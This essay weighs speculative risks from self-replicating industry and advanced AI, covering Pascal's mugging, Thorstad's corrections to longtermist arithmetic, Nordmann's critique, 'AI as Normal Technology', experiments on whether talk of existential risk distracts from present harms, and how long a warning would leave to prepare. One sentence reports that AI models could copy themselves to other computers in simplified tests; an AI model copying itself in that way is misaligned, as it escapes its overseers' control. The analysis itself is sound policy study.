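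One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but small risks can add up. If an aircraft had 100,000 independent faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash on any flight, ignoring them all would mean a crash on nearly one flight in ten. Another response is to give larger promises lower probabilities unless there is evidence for them. This is a reason to discount the stranger's promise, which came with no evidence, but it doesn't specify how quickly the probability should fall as promises grow.

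Self-replicating industry is not a mugging in this sense, because it is much more likely than some events people insure against. Even Timothy B. Lee, the sceptic in the debate over self-sufficient AI, thinks it will probably happen eventually.

The third premise reintroduces tiny probabilities, because one researcher's work might change the outcome by only one part in a billion. That alone is no reason to dismiss the work. A single vote also rarely decides a national election, but past results provide a rough estimate of the chance. There is no comparable evidence for how much a paper written in 2026 would affect factories in 2060. The mugging objection is strongest when someone multiplies a guess of this kind by an astronomical number of lives.

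### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones, but thinks the usual calculations contain three mistakes.

The first is to treat the risk over all of history as something people today can control. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries requires r to be below about two in a million. Many researchers who worry about existential risk put r at 15 to 20 per cent for this century. Bostrom's apparently tiny change could therefore require the risk to fall roughly 100,000-fold and stay there for a billion years.

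The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. People saved from one catastrophe may die in the next, so if the risk per century is a constant r, the expected number of future centuries is only (1 − r)/r, which is four when the risk is 20 per cent. Thorstad's recalculated figures show how much this matters.

| Setting | Future lives with no extinction risk | At 20% risk per century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
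|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, Bostrom's population | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Milky Way, Greaves and MacAskill's population | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The Milky Way figures are still too high, because they assume the galaxy is full from the start. If filling it took half a million years, humanity would first have to survive 5,000 centuries. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹. However, the risk might fall as people spread out, since a disaster at one star need not reach the others.

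These corrections can reverse a practical conclusion. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. At their highest estimate of that risk, 2 per cent per century, the programme would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century and the programme affects only this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. If the total risk were 1 per cent, half of it biological, the programme would cost $50 and look better than global health. So people who think the world is extremely dangerous have a weaker case for this kind of spending.

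The third mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as resources allow. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born, according to one projection Thorstad cites. He also tests a model by Christian Tarsney in which people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a long-term project does more good than a global health programme if the extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad finds that this threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent if each colony grows for a thousand years before sending ships to a star five light years away. Freitas's replicating probes, which would cover ten light years every 600 years, would spread more slowly than Tarsney assumes but faster than Thorstad does.

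Defenders of the original argument can reply that the risk may be high now but fall to almost nothing later. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and 10¹⁶ people would eventually live in that case, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would still be worth a million lives (10¹⁶ × 0.01 × 10⁻⁸). The reply is valid, but nearly all of the remaining value then depends on a guess about conditions millions of years from now. Pascal's mugging is troubling for a similar reason. The case for studying self-replicating industry is more secure if it rests on the military, economic and environmental effects that people alive today might see.

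### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) objects to a step that comes before any multiplication. He describes arguments that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a demand for immediate action. One example is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. The conclusion treats the possibility as a given, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

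Nordmann accepts asking what would follow if a technology existed, but he objects to acting on the answer without checking whether the technology is likely. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life in a flooded world. He also thinks that many visions of the future confuse what is physically possible with what engineers can build.

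Nordmann's practical concern is that ethical attention is scarce. Philosophers were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, but he thought the electrodes surgeons were already implanting to change patients' moods and movements deserved more attention. He also argues that the burden of proof stays with the enthusiasts. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption. Nordmann replies that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to prepare for it.

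This criticism applies to anyone who repeats Binder's yearly doubling without its condition that machines can do all the work. Grunwald, who also writes on the ethics of nanotechnology, is more positive about speculation. He thinks it has a place in reflection on future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it should not be presented as applied ethics.

Nordmann's 2007 doubts about molecular manufacturing look sound, since the best published result of 2026 is an X made of 18 carbon atoms. His examples also included the idea that machines might become independent enough for criminal law to hold them responsible. That has not been necessary, but by 2026 AI models could copy themselves to other computers in simplified tests, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss both ideas as equally remote.

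He does allow examining a vision if it is used to justify currently funded research. Robots that build robots meet this condition, because 1X's founder calls this a long-term goal and investors are paying for the work. One can ask whether the companies' promises are credible, and who would benefit, without assuming that the companies will succeed. This condition gives much less reason to examine interstellar replicators.

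### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because even when AI methods improve suddenly, companies have to turn them into products and customers have to change how they work.

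Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Learning by practice can also be slow when mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

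Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of very rapid takeoff, so they see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen problems such as inequality if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

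Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with it and still see a one-in-ten chance of much faster change, which would be enough for the second premise. But they distrust such numbers. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, reports that they think estimates of AI risk aren't based on anything comparable to the accident records insurers use.

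Their argument about adoption is more persuasive for the start of self-replicating industry than for its later growth. Existing companies would have to trust the robots, redesign their plants and teach AI what their workers know, which could take decades. But a fully automated industry could grow by reinvesting its own output, without every other factory having to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly at all, and rejects the idea that people should put off preparing for a risk because it is not immediate.

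### Do distant scenarios distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

The claim that long-term scenarios distract from present AI is partly about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. This requires the talk to cause the investment and the investment to cause the neglect. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The paper finds more substance in the worry about technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves, though it questions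 whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

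Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three questions.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales, neither statistically significant after correction |
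| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in capability, impact or likelihood after correction |

The corrections account for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, because with so many, some would appear true by chance. The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely throughout.

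Study 3 is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or job losses. It found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance, and its uncorrected P-value implies that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The 0.42-point drop in the smaller Study 2 does suggest distraction, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

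The experiments do not show how institutions divide their time and money. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a research funder has a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The participants were members of the public who answered soon after reading a few headlines, and none of them had to choose which bill to debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open. To answer them, researchers could compare grants, hearings and enforcement staff before and after a surge of interest in existential risk, while accounting for events such as the release of ChatGPT.

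Some evidence also suggests that people don't pay attention to distant dangers for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Campaigners who want the public to think about self-replicating industry may therefore do better by starting with its effects on work.

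### Four distinctions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

Arguments about distraction usually assume that AI problems fall into two groups, near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that these labels merge four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The answers often go together, but not always. The table gives rough judgements on all four questions for some examples.

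| Example | AI needed | Time of effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid falls on a factory worker | Present | Immediate | High | One person |
| AI that depends on personal data changes what people expect of privacy | Present | Decades | Moderate | Whole societies |
| Automated industry doubles its output every year | Much more advanced | Years after it starts | Low | The world |
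| Probes replicate at other stars | Much more advanced | Centuries or more | Very low | The galaxy |

The second example is easy to miss if people think only of present problems or superhuman machines. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such lasting effects of present systems, along with the effects of moderately better AI over the next five to ten years.

The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether useful work was possible so early. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expressed this doubt by comparing fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation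 on Mars.

Some work also addresses both present harms and long-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from present AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated misinformation made governments trust each other less, they would find it harder to agree on limits for automated industry. Reducing misinformation would be useful now and might make such agreements easier to reach later.

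### Preparation time and warning time

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma that affects every decision about when to act on a new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Ellery's lunar factory, which needs imported salt, shows how this might work. Engineers could easily build in this safeguard at the design stage, but would find it much harder to add once a thousand factories could run without the salt. At the design stage, however, they would have to guess whether runaway growth was a real danger. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

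The dilemma leads to the rule that preparation should start early if it would take longer than the warning, meaning the time between the first clear sign of a change and the point when it is too late to respond. When the warning is longer, it makes sense to wait for the sign.

For an industry that grows at a steady rate, the warning is easy to calculate:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(share at the deadline ÷ share when noticed)

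Suppose people notice automated industry when it produces 1 per cent of today's industrial output, and have to be ready by the time it produces 100 per cent. That growth takes about seven doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), so if its output doubles every year, they have about seven years to prepare.

| Doubling time | Warning if noticed at 1% | Warning if noticed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
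| 1 year | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 6 years | 40 years | 60 years |

The deadline could also come sooner. If one country could dominate the others once its automated industry reached 10 per cent of today's world output, the warning time after it reached 1 per cent would be only 3.3 doublings.

Seven years is enough to train inspectors or write a safety standard, but it may not be enough to negotiate a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear weapon exploded. Governments can act faster when the groundwork exists. Scientists identified the danger that certain chemicals posed to the ozone layer in 1974. Other researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on those chemicals two years later. Inexpensive early research can therefore reduce the work left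 to do when a warning comes.

The rule applies differently to the three scenarios. For self-replicating industry, work on agreements and ways to verify them should start before the growth does, because a yearly doubling would leave little time afterwards. Molecular assemblers might multiply within hours, so a warning after someone had built one would be nearly useless. But researchers would first have to build a working molecular arm and then one that could build another, and each step would give some notice. Interstellar probes would require a large industry in space. People would probably have decades to decide whether to allow a launch while that industry grew, so most of the planning can wait until the growth begins.

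### Measures that help in either case

Early preparation can still waste money if the scenario never happens. Let c be the cost of a measure, b its benefit even without the scenario, B its extra benefit if the scenario occurs, and p the probability of the scenario. The measure is worthwhile if

b + pB > c.

If a plan's benefits would exceed its cost even without the scenario, people don't need to agree on how likely the scenario is. If the plan would help only in the scenario, the probability of the scenario has to be larger than the plan's cost divided by its benefit there. For example, a plan that costs $10 million and would be worth $1 billion in the scenario, but nothing otherwise, makes sense only if the scenario has more than a 1 per cent chance. Even then, something else might be a better use of the money.

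| Measure | Benefit without the scenario | Extra benefit if industry starts to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting robot accidents and failures | Safer workplaces | Evidence of how reliable robots are without people |
| Outside audits of advanced AI | Earlier detection of faults and misuse | Warning that AI can run factories |
| Statistics on robots, chips and staff in each plant | Better planning for jobs and supply | Warning that people are becoming unnecessary |
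| Treaty limiting the growth of automated industry | Little | Possibly very large |
| Defences against escaped molecular replicators | Very little | None unless industry reaches the molecular stage |

Kapoor and Narayanan support several measures of the first kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is useful whether or not an attacker used AI. They also list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas where people already agree, whether or not they consider AI normal. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*,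 similarly argues for resilience and risk management in a national strategy that covers present AI, more advanced systems and robots.

Kapoor and Narayanan are much more sceptical of restricting who can have advanced AI. They argue that nuclear controls worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas rivals can match a leading AI model within months. This objection is weaker for self-replicating industry, which would be much harder to hide. They also think restrictions need a stronger justification when they target harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A ban on factory robots in 2026 would do at least the first two, and it would give up real benefits to prevent growth that may never start.

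Measures that help in either case can still miss the most important signs. Accident reports would show how often robots injure people, but not whether a plant could keep running without its mechanics. Someone would have to collect that information deliberately. A House of Lords committee warned against exaggerated fears of extinction but also pointed to a lack of early-warning indicators for catastrophic risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

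Governments could make such indicators more useful by deciding in advance how to respond to them. They might agree to begin treaty negotiations when plants that run and repair themselves without people produce 0.1 per cent of industrial output. If those plants' output then doubled every year, it would take about ten years to match that of today's industry. Before output reaches that threshold, the policy would cost little more than collecting the statistics and keeping a few people ready to negotiate.
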